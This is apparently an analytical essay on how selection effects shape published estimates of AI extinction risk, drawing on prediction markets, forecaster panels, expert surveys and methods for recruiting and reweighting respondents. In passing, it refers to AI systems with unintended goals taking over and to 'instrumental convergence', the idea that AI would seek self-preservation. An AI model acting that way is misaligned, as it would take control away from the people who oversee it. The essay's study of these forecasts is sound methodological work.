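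A sceptic who thinks the true risk is 0.1% has almost no financial reason to push down the price in an AI doom market. A Manifold user with the pseudonym Scrooge McDuck makes the same point about No holders and says that such markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them polls weighted by mana. The people who trade in these markets either care enough about the subject to tie up their mana for decades or hope to sell to someone more worried or less worried than themselves.

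The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem with a market on extinction by 2030 that refunds its traders in 2027, before the answer can be known, but lets them keep profits from earlier trades. In early 2025 his market stood at 13%, while another user's ordinary market on nearly the same question was at 5%. The difference could come from the better incentive to buy Yes, or from Yudkowsky's followers, who expect disaster more than most people do and are more likely to come across his market.

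Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying people without waiting for the outcome at all. After each forecast, the market closes with some probability. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so that person's forecast, q, stands in for the truth. Nearly everyone else receives a payment that depends on their own forecast, p, through the expression

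q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is greatest when p equals q. Worried and unworried forecasters could then both earn something for careful work on extinction. The method doesn't change who turns up, though. If most traders come from a community that expects disaster, the last one probably will too, and a sceptic who knows this can earn more by giving a higher number than they believe.

### A small team of good forecasters

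Samotsvety began with three people who had competed as a team. They invited others with strong records, mostly from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and added some good forecasters they knew socially. The group acknowledges that these additions tilted it towards effective altruism. When 11 members forecast AI risk in September 2022, the group therefore published a separate aggregate for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining.

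| Forecast | All 11 | The five less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| AI with unintended goals takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI exists by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five were slightly more confident than the full group that AGI would arrive this century, but they thought it much less dangerous. Views about when AGI will arrive therefore explain little of the difference between 25% and 14%.

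Samotsvety combined forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest, converting the rest to odds, and taking the geometric mean. If dropping the extremes made little difference, the other six members' forecasts of a takeover must have averaged about 38%. That is a large split inside one team, but individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so one or two people could have produced much of it.

The 14% is not a corrected estimate either. The five had accepted invitations to a team that spent several weekly meetings on Carlsmith's report, and several had since become more involved in effective altruism. The 14% is still far above the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, which is a narrower outcome, even though a few Samotsvety members are superforecasters. Forecasters with accurate records can evidently hold very different views on AI, so the choice of whom to invite matters a great deal.

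The member who published the forecasts said he would defer most to individuals with good judgment who had spent a very long time thinking about AI risk. This makes sense if studying the risk improves a forecast, but few people spend years on a danger they think is negligible.

### The survey of AI safety leaders

The highest median from any recent survey of specialists comes from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

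The question didn't specify a cause, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.

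At least five choices separate these 59 people from AI researchers in general: they entered the field and rose in it, the organisers invited them, they chose to come, they answered the survey, and they agreed to publication. The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated work, and that the need for consent is a further source of bias.

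Letting attendees keep their answers private could bias the published mean. Suppose another 20 attendees answered but kept their answers private, with a mean of 10%. The mean for everyone who answered would then be 28% instead of 34%. People with very high estimates might also prefer to stay private, which would make the published mean too low.

Critics on an online forum objected that the summit did not represent even the AI safety field. One guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Another listed groups that such a summit could miss, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An attendee thought about half of the groups on that list were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the median, and more campaigners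 would have raised it. So the survey clearly overstates concern among AI researchers in general, but it could overstate or understate concern within AI safety.

The first critic also complained that attendees had received essays by prominent members of the community before the survey. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. The essays mostly argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, so they are more likely to have affected answers about spending than the estimate of total risk.

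The spending answers are weak evidence against the suspicion that safety leaders exaggerate risk to attract money to their own work. Their mean answer on resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People exaggerating that danger to raise funds would be unlikely to ask for less. However, some may have meant only that other problems receive too little.

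### Estimates that people volunteer

In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic published their views on social media. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the probability above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

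Selection is especially strong here because the speakers chose to speak and reporters then chose among them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers. Three of them could post the same warnings whether 30 or 700 of their colleagues would put the risk above 10%. A colleague who thinks the risk is 0.1% has less reason to post, and reporters have less reason to cover that view. So although the posts are good evidence of what Hubinger thinks, they are very weak evidence of the typical Anthropic researcher's view.

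Further support is weaker evidence than the number of names might suggest. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. His opinion may well be better informed than most, but people who had worked on the subject for a decade were the most likely to speak up.

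Headlines add another layer of selection because they include only part of a forecast. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* leaves out Hubinger's ten-year horizon. Here the omission makes the claim sound milder, since a 10% chance within a decade is much more alarming than a 10% chance at some point.

Reporters also collect such numbers into lists. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The mean, using the midpoint of each range, is 38%, or 17.5% without Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, is on the list but can't be included in an average because he gave no number. He said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear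 holocaust. Hinton called all such figures wild guesses, and Scribner adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. Coxon denied that the warnings were marketing and said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Both accounts could be true of different people, and exaggerating and softening would bias public statements in opposite directions. VandeHei and Allen spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. They argue that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. Insiders' knowledge is a fair reason to listen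 to them, but it doesn't show how many of them agree. An anonymous survey of all technical staff could measure that and test Marks's claim about seniority.

### Sorting into and out of safety work

Some of the difference between the risk estimates of AI safety specialists and other researchers would exist even if nobody ever changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 new researchers are choosing a field, and 100 of them put AI extinction risk at 20% while the other 900 put it at 2%. If 30% of the worried group and 1% of the others go into safety work, the safety field gets 30 worried people and 9 others. Its median estimate is 20% and its mean is 16%, while the mean for all 1,000 is 3.8%.

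Among the 961 who choose other fields, the mean is 3.3%, hardly lower than before. Sorting distorts the small group's average far more than the large group's. It can easily explain why safety specialists give high estimates, but it can explain little of why a large profession gives low ones.

Sorting could matter more for a small group of general forecasters. A talented forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone may stop answering questions about elections and go to work on AI safety. The remaining superforecasters would then be less worried than the full set of people with their abilities. The gap between the two groups would widen because such moves would lower the average level of concern among superforecasters and raise it among people working on AI safety.

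Researchers who build AI may also have chosen their work because they see little danger in it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, raise this possibility about the ESPAI respondents, whose estimates could be too low if people who feared the technology had avoided the career. Both kinds of sorting can happen at once inside a laboratory, where safety teams attract worried people and resignations like Coxon's remove some of them. A survey of current staff would miss everyone who had left.

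Refusals to answer can bias a survey in either direction. Some sceptics decline surveys whose premises they reject, as some researchers did with the ESPAI, and worried laboratory employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Employees also have a financial interest in believing that their product is safe, while safety researchers have one in believing that it is dangerous, since their field would shrink if the danger disappeared. Critics can find a motive for almost any estimate, so a motive alone is a poor reason to adjust one. It is a better reason when someone can measure its effect, for example by comparing the same people's public and anonymous answers.

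### Learning as a rival explanation

Many people in AI safety would accept that they are more worried than other researchers, but would say they became worried by studying good arguments that most people have not studied. If they are right, correcting estimates for group membership would remove knowledge along with bias.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 paper by Severin Field, reports answers from 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those he contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, but most of the safety researchers who replied came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the study. Field asked how familiar respondents were with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Only 21% knew this term at least fairly well.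 People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

A correlation of −0.23 is weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation, because they both know the vocabulary and worry about the risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their mean answer to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All the safety researchers' published means match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

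Seven people can matter a lot in a sample of this size. The published means and the spread of the answers imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between being a safety researcher and rejecting the statement. If being a safety researcher also correlated with knowing the term at just under 0.6, the product of the two correlations would be 0.23, which could explain the whole result even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else. Calculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this happened.

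Field's study also included an experiment, which is better evidence on learning. Respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Because the assignment was random, sorting could not explain a difference between the groups. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show a real effect.

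The experiment could only have detected a large effect. About 22 people per passage, 87 in total, reached the final part of the survey. With a typical spread of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the final answers for two passages would have to differ by around 0.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The people who left partway may also have reacted differently from those who stayed. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, which makes it a poor substitute for years of study.

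### An audience that came to hear about extinction

Kestin and Soares found a larger change at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

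The audience's median answer on arrival was the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% for ESPAI respondents on a question that did not assume unimpeded development. Another item quoted a public statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed since those polls, but the differences suggest that a title like that one strongly affects who attends.

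After the event, the median answer was the 60% to 80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The ESPAI respondents' mean, calculated the same way, was 16%. The audience's mean was already 34 percentage points higher than that before the talk, and the event added about 6 points, or about a fifth of the initial difference.

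The changes depended on what people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most and people who had heard the arguments before changed theirs least, which is roughly what we would expect if the audience was learning. Social pressure could produce the same pattern if newcomers were more eager to agree with the speaker, though the anonymous survey should have reduced that. The fall among experts comes from two people. No comparison group heard a different talk, and half the audience did not complete both surveys.

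Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with the audience's estimates. Everyone there had chosen to attend, which could hide a link that exists in the wider population. A beginner who attends an evening talk about human extinction is probably more worried than most beginners, whereas an expert might come out of professional interest. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't rule out the learning theory, which predicts that people who had already studied the arguments would arrive more worried.

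If people change their estimates after hearing an argument, that doesn't show the argument is right. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of Americans, who estimated the risk before and after reading an argument. A commenter on AI Impacts' site observed that adding counterarguments reversed the change. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", but if the result holds, the effect of studying AI risk on people's estimates depends heavily on who picks the reading. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) tested several essays on readers of a blog and found little sign that any of the essays arguing for AI risk was more persuasive than the others. Readers may respond more to which side an essay takes than to the details of its case.

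### Comparisons that could separate learning from sorting

Most of the published comparisons fit both explanations. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only cause.

| Comparison | If only learning matters | If only sorting matters |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the arguments and people who don't | The informed are more worried | The informed are more worried |
| The same people before and after they enter safety work | Worry rises after they enter | Worry is already high before they enter |
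| A random half of a general sample studies the arguments for weeks | That half becomes more worried | The two halves stay alike |
| People who studied the arguments and then left the field | They are still worried | They are less worried than those who stayed |

The first row covers Field's correlation and the higher estimates from ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. No amount of additional data of this kind would help.

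For the second row, researchers would have to survey people early, for example at the start of a doctorate, and again several years later. If the estimates of those who went into safety work were 10 percentage points above their classmates' at the start and 15 points above at the end, two-thirds of the final gap would have existed before they entered the field. The rest could come from learning or from the influence of new colleagues.

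An experiment like the one in the third row would have to pay a broad sample of people, including those who found the subject silly, to read good material from both sides. It would also have to keep them until the end, because people would otherwise sort themselves again by dropping out. Suppose an argument has three stages. At each stage, half of the remaining readers are convinced for reasons unrelated to the argument's quality, and the rest stop reading. Of 1,000 people, 125 would finish, all of them convinced. A survey of those who know the whole argument would then find complete agreement, whether the argument was good or bad.

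Two groups have done something close to this experiment, though without random assignment, and their results point in opposite directions. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates after weeks of study, but the institute had picked them because their estimates were low. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and almost all of them put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more. The member who published their forecasts had expected a lot of scepticism, but nobody had recorded the forecasters' estimates before they read the report.

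The people in the last row are the hardest to find, because someone who studies AI risk for a year, decides that it is small and moves to another field won't be on any list of AI risk experts. Fellowships and courses have lists of their former participants, and could ask all of them for an estimate, including those who now do something else.

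## Recruiting forecasters so that opinion matters less to who takes part

A new survey can start with a list of the people it should represent, unlike a forecasting website or an invitation-only summit. Its organisers can then try to make the decision to take part depend less on a person's view of AI risk.

The procedure has seven steps: name the target population, build the sampling frame by a rule that others can repeat, keep the specific topic out of the invitation, pay people, remind them, follow up with a random sample of those who still don't answer, and record who drops out. Several of these steps raise the response rate, but that alone doesn't make them worthwhile. If a reminder brings in more people with the same views as the earlier respondents, the survey's mean and bias don't change.

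Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 studies and found almost no link between response rates and bias, but later evidence has qualified that finding. *Against All Odds*, an article on falling response rates, cites Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found less bias where response rates were higher. This doesn't show that raising the response rate in one survey will reduce its bias, since organisers who get many replies may also do other things better. Each step taken to recruit forecasters therefore needs its own evidence.

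### Choosing the population and the list

Bias in a sample can be measured only against a named target population, though naming one doesn't reduce the bias. LEAP's target population is the prominent experts whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 survey of a broader group, people in the United States who work on AI and had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. A sample with many well-known AI safety researchers could misrepresent Pew's population but still represent LEAP's.

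A written rule for building the list of forecasters stops organisers from filling it with people they know. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's list of computer scientists began with the 200 most-cited authors in AI, 100 highly cited researchers at earlier stages of their careers, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences. Economists came mainly from citation rankings, and industry staff from the companies with the leading models or the most investment. For policy, the team picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or groups within them.

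Some evidence suggests that such rules reduce selection. The XPT had no sampling frame for its experts, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup. Only 14% of the experts on LEAP's initial list had ties to the movement, even though the team counted anyone whose employer had ever received funding from it. The two projects were meant to recruit different kinds of experts, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

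A rule also stops organisers from dropping people who seem irrelevant. LEAP's search for highly cited AI authors covered topics such as mineral prospecting and solar radiation forecasting, whose specialists may never have thought about extinction from AI. If the target population is prominent AI researchers, these specialists belong on the list, and removing them because they have no view on the risk would itself create a selection effect.

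### Keeping the topic out of the invitation

In 2000 Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed leverage-salience theory to explain why people agree to surveys. Each feature of a survey, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, attracts some people and repels others. A feature's leverage is how strongly it attracts or repels someone, and its salience is how prominent the invitation makes it. An invitation that names human extinction as the topic would probably attract worried researchers and repel those who find the idea silly, while a vaguer invitation reduces both effects.

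Experiments give this step some support. Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko reported in 2004 that groups such as teachers and new parents had about 40% higher odds of taking part in a survey when its topic was likely to interest them. A difference of that size between worried and unworried researchers would be almost enough to move the ESPAI median below 5%. But interest in a topic is not the same as an opinion about it, and further experiments by Groves and colleagues in 2006 gave mixed results on whether such interest biases the answers.

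Pew Research Center's first 600 invitations produced very few completed surveys, so it rewrote them to be more appealing and to emphasise the topic. It also waited for the academic year to start and added a $25 gift card, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the new wording. Among people who work on AI, emphasising AI is less likely to select for opinion than emphasising extinction, but it could still attract more responses from those with strong views about AI's effects on society.

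The ESPAI team kept its invitation vague, which probably helped, though it did not run an experiment to test this. But an invitation must still be honest enough for people to give informed consent, and some will leave when they discover the topic.

### Paying and reminding people

Payment should matter most to people who have little other reason to respond. If worried researchers would respond without pay, offering it would mainly add less worried researchers and so reduce the bias.

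Paying people more to take part can make a sample less representative. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a Norwegian survey about work during the 2020 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of adults, randomly varied the payment it offered them, and linked everyone to government records, which showed how the people who did not take part were faring at work. Larger payments raised participation but also increased the bias, because the people they added were even less like the nonparticipants than those who had answered for less.

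Payments and reminders also changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues attribute this to two groups of nonparticipants who, in their data, differed from participants in opposite ways. Some saw the invitation but thought the payment too low, and others never saw it. A larger payment can persuade only people who saw the invitation, while a reminder can reach those who missed it.

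The ESPAI team therefore could not assume that its $50 payment reduced bias just because more people answered. But the Norwegian survey does not show that paying AI researchers makes a survey worse, because it measured jobs and earnings, and nobody knows whether researchers who respond only if paid more are more or less worried about AI.

The kind of reward may also affect who takes part. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) reports a survey of professors at 158 American research institutions, who were randomly offered nothing, a gift card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both rewards. A charity vote might particularly appeal to effective altruists, who tend to worry more about AI, so cash is probably safer for a survey on AI risk.

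### Using payments to measure selection

Organisers can also use payments to measure selection by choosing at random who gets which offer. The groups start with the same mix of opinions, apart from chance, so a difference between their answers suggests that the payment changed who replied.

In an invented survey, a low payment gets 10% of people to respond, and 60% of those respondents put AI extinction risk at 5% or more. A high payment gets 20% to respond, and 54% of them do. The high-payment respondents consist of the 10% who would have answered anyway and another 10% whom the extra money brought in. If x is the share of the added people who give at least 5%, then

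0.10 × 60% + 0.10 × x = 0.20 × 54%

This gives x = 48%. People who need more persuading are less worried, so the low-payment survey probably overstates concern.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that anyone who would respond to the low payment would also respond to the high one. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) cites survey researchers who expect this because payment makes up for the lack of other motives. The assumption could fail here if a large payment from a foundation concerned about AI made some sceptics suspicious. The high payment would then miss some people whom the low payment would have recruited, and the 48% would not apply to the people whom the extra money added.

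Methods that use random payments also assume that payment affects who responds but not what they say, according to *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024). But someone who earns $200 for a survey might think harder about it, or feel obliged to give the answer the sponsor seems to want.

Even if both assumptions hold, the views of the 80% of the population who did not answer are unknown. If they all resembled the people who answered only for the high payment, the population share would be 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 48% = 49.2%, and the median would be just below 5%. If the share instead fell by 12 percentage points with each further tenth of the population until it reached zero, the population share would be 18%. The experiment shows the direction of selection among people whom money can persuade, but not which of these figures is closer to the truth.

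Testing whether payment changes the mix of opinion among respondents requires a long list of people to invite. For a difference between 60% and 54% to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, each payment group would need nearly 4,000 invitations. A four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 8,000 per group. The ESPAI list of 20,000 would be long enough, but its paid and unpaid pilot groups each had only about 1,000 people. Pew offered its gift card to a random half of 400 people. Both tests could show whether payment raised the response rate, but they were too small to detect a modest difference in opinion.

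Researchers who survey professors already use this approach. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), 1.9% of those who received no incentive or reminder took part, compared with about 4.5% of those who received both incentives and two reminders. The paper used this variation to apply the economist James Heckman's 1979 method, which estimates how likely each person was to respond, given the offer they received, and tests whether that likelihood is related to their answers after allowing for known characteristics. A survey of AI researchers could do the same at little extra cost, since its organisers would be paying many of them anyway.

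### Pursuing nonrespondents and recording departures

After the last reminder, organisers can choose a small random sample of nonrespondents and work much harder to reach them, with phone calls, personal letters or larger payments. This can be more informative than sending everyone another email. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012), which concerns surveys that recruit through participants' contacts, treats following up with nonrespondents as essential to a thorough check for bias.

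Suppose the organisers of the invented high-payment survey follow up with 100 of the people who did not respond. Sixty answer, and 45% of those give at least 5%. Before the follow-up, the share of the population giving at least 5% could have been anywhere from 10.8% to 90.8%, depending on what the missing 80% thought. The 60 answers represent 60% of the missing group, or 48% of the population, so only 32% remains unknown. Ignoring sampling error, the share now lies between 32.4% and 64.4%. If only 11% of the follow-up sample had answered, as in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the range would still be about 71 points wide.

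The follow-up can reduce bias only if it reaches people whom the original survey could not. In the Norwegian survey, the people who joined when offered extra payment were especially unlike those who still didn't take part, so Dutz and colleagues question the common advice to raise the response rate in a subsample and count those people more heavily. A follow-up that tries several ways of reaching people seems less vulnerable to this problem than one that relies on money alone.

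Recording who leaves can reveal bias, though it doesn't prevent it. In a repeated survey, the organisers have earlier forecasts from the people who leave, so they can check whether worried people were more or less likely to stay. They should ask about AI risk in the first round, before anyone drops out.

### LEAP's panel

LEAP is the fullest recent attempt to recruit experts by rule. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys. The team added more names when it needed more participants, and this table shows how many people from the lists took part:

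| Field | Initial list | Expanded list | Took part | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The other 59 experts may have joined through referrals, since the team let people on the list recommend others and invited 172 more this way. The superforecasters were far more willing to take part. The team invited 67 through the company Good Judgment, and the panel has 60, so nonresponse probably affected their forecasts much less than the experts'.

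Inviting more people adds participants without fixing nonresponse. At think tanks where 10% or fewer had responded, the LEAP team invited 20 more people. If only the most worried employees tend to accept, inviting more staff will mostly add other worried employees.

The team compared the people who answered its first survey with its initial list:

| Characteristic | Initial list | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
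| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% |
| Men | 77% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 |

If all the respondents had come from the initial list, people with ties to effective altruism would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as others, and staff of top labs about 40% as likely. These ratios are approximate because the list was expanded and some respondents came through referrals, but they suggest that people's views affected who joined despite a well-designed list and generous pay. The institute's close links with effective altruism may have attracted some people more than others. The team found that its aggregates hardly changed when it gave less weight to respondents with ties to the movement, but the first three surveys were mostly about AI's progress and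 adoption. The movement's members may differ less from other experts on those topics than on extinction.

Paying a large panel of experts is expensive. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 per survey. If all 339 did so, the total would be $678,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to support the panel, which would cover those payments for about 19 months. The grant came from a programme on the risks of advanced AI, which could itself discourage sceptics from taking part.

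The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. The later losses ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers. Some panelists also skip questions because they have inside information, which is honest but removes the forecasts of people who may know most about the answer.

### Why LEAP's groups mostly agree

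LEAP found few differences between experts from different fields on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had only 68 to 119 people, so the tests could easily have missed moderate differences.

Experts and superforecasters were also close. The team found no statistically significant difference between them on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were large. The median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales from recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

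This seems to contradict the XPT, where experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Different questions probably explain part of the discrepancy. LEAP's early surveys covered topics such as investment and maths tests, and included past figures where these existed, so both groups had the same starting point. There are no such figures for extinction. The XPT groups also disagreed more about AI's effects than about how quickly it would improve, so LEAP mostly covered the topic on which they had been closer.

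Recruitment may also have contributed, since LEAP chose experts for their prominence rather than their interest in existential risk. Timing may have contributed too, since the XPT took place before the release of ChatGPT, and rapid progress since then may have raised superforecasters' expectations.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a separately recruited sample of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It too found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group, which makes it less likely that LEAP's result is peculiar to one panel. But the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both studies and recruited from similar lists, and again the questions were not about extinction.

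The two samples did differ on one important forecast, the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The median economist in the new sample gave it 10%. LEAP put the same scenarios to its own panel in February 2026, and its median economist gave it 20%. The new survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February, so some economists may have answered before recent advances. Chance could also have contributed, since one sample had 69 economists and the other had 54. Still, this twofold difference between two carefully recruited samples of economists is larger than the difference between most of the groups within LEAP.

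To separate the three explanations, the institute could ask LEAP's experts and superforecasters the XPT's exact extinction question, and also ask new experts recruited through advertisements, as in 2022. If the advertisements again attracted experts whose estimates were much higher than those of LEAP's experts, recruitment would explain much of the old gap. If both groups of experts now agreed with the superforecasters, the passage of time would be the better explanation. If both groups still gave far higher estimates than the superforecasters, then LEAP's experts and superforecasters agree on other subjects mostly because of the questions LEAP asked.

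### Pew's broader sample

Pew Research Center found 8,377 eligible names and had email addresses for 94.7% of them. About 13% of the people it emailed completed the survey, nearly twice LEAP's 7%, although LEAP asks for a much larger commitment. The conferences Pew sampled from ranged from research meetings to trade shows and included events on AI ethics, which the ESPAI frame left out. Pew's sample is therefore better than LEAP's for describing American AI professionals in general, but worse for finding out what prominent people expect. Pew asked for opinions rather than probabilities of extinction, so its results can't be used to confirm or refute anyone's risk estimate.

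Pew did not reweight its experts because no reliable figures exist for the makeup of the whole profession, and it warns that the results represent only those who responded. Its margin of error of 3.1 percentage points covers only random error. By Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.05 between responding and giving a particular answer would shift a result near 50% by about 6.5 points, about twice the published margin.

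### Eminent experts and quotas by opinion

Choosing eminent people makes a panel more persuasive to policymakers but leaves few replacements for those who refuse. LEAP's computer scientists include ten of the 200 most-cited AI authors (5%), and the panel may include others who are counted as industry staff. It also includes 12 of the 173 people (7%) on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI. That 7% matches the overall rate, so fame did not obviously make people less willing to join.

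A greater danger is that people can become eminent because of their opinions. Journalists may consider someone influential in AI because that person keeps warning about it or dismissing the warnings. Citation counts are less prone to this problem, but they favour long careers and popular subfields. Prominent people may also find it harder to change a forecast they have already defended in public.

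An organiser worried that too few sceptics will take part could set quotas by prior opinion, for example by recruiting equal numbers of people who put AI extinction risk above and below 5%. Like the institute's adversarial collaboration, such a survey could help explain why people disagree, but it couldn't show what the profession believes.

LEAP used a milder version for its referrals, asking people to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This should produce a wider range of views than asking them to name friends. It doesn't guarantee balance, because the invited opponents can still refuse and people may pick critics they find reasonable.

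Quotas become more useful if the organiser first sends everyone on the list a one-minute survey with a single question about risk. More people would probably answer that than join a year-long panel. The organiser could then recruit enough people from each side for a detailed study and weight each side by its share of the short survey's responses. The result would still depend on who answered the short survey, but the weight given to sceptics would no longer depend on how many were willing to commit to a long panel.

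## Reweighting a sample by its members' characteristics

Even careful recruitment can produce an unrepresentative sample. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of LEAP's initial list but 28% of those who answered its first survey. Analysts can try to correct such an imbalance by reweighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the target population on known characteristics.

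To reweight a sample, an analyst needs to know each respondent's characteristics and how common those characteristics are in the target population. The analyst also has to assume that, among people who share the recorded characteristics, respondents and nonrespondents hold the same opinions on average.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification divides the population into cells, which are groups of people who share a characteristic or a combination of them. The analyst averages the answers within each cell and then combines the averages according to the size of each cell in the population:

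estimate = Σ (Nj × yj) / Σ Nj

Here Nj is the number of people in the population who belong to cell j, and yj is the mean answer of the respondents in that cell. Giving each respondent a weight produces the same result:

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

Weighting the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's poll by the number of people invited from each lowered the mean from 18% to about 12%. This was post-stratification, with each group as a cell.

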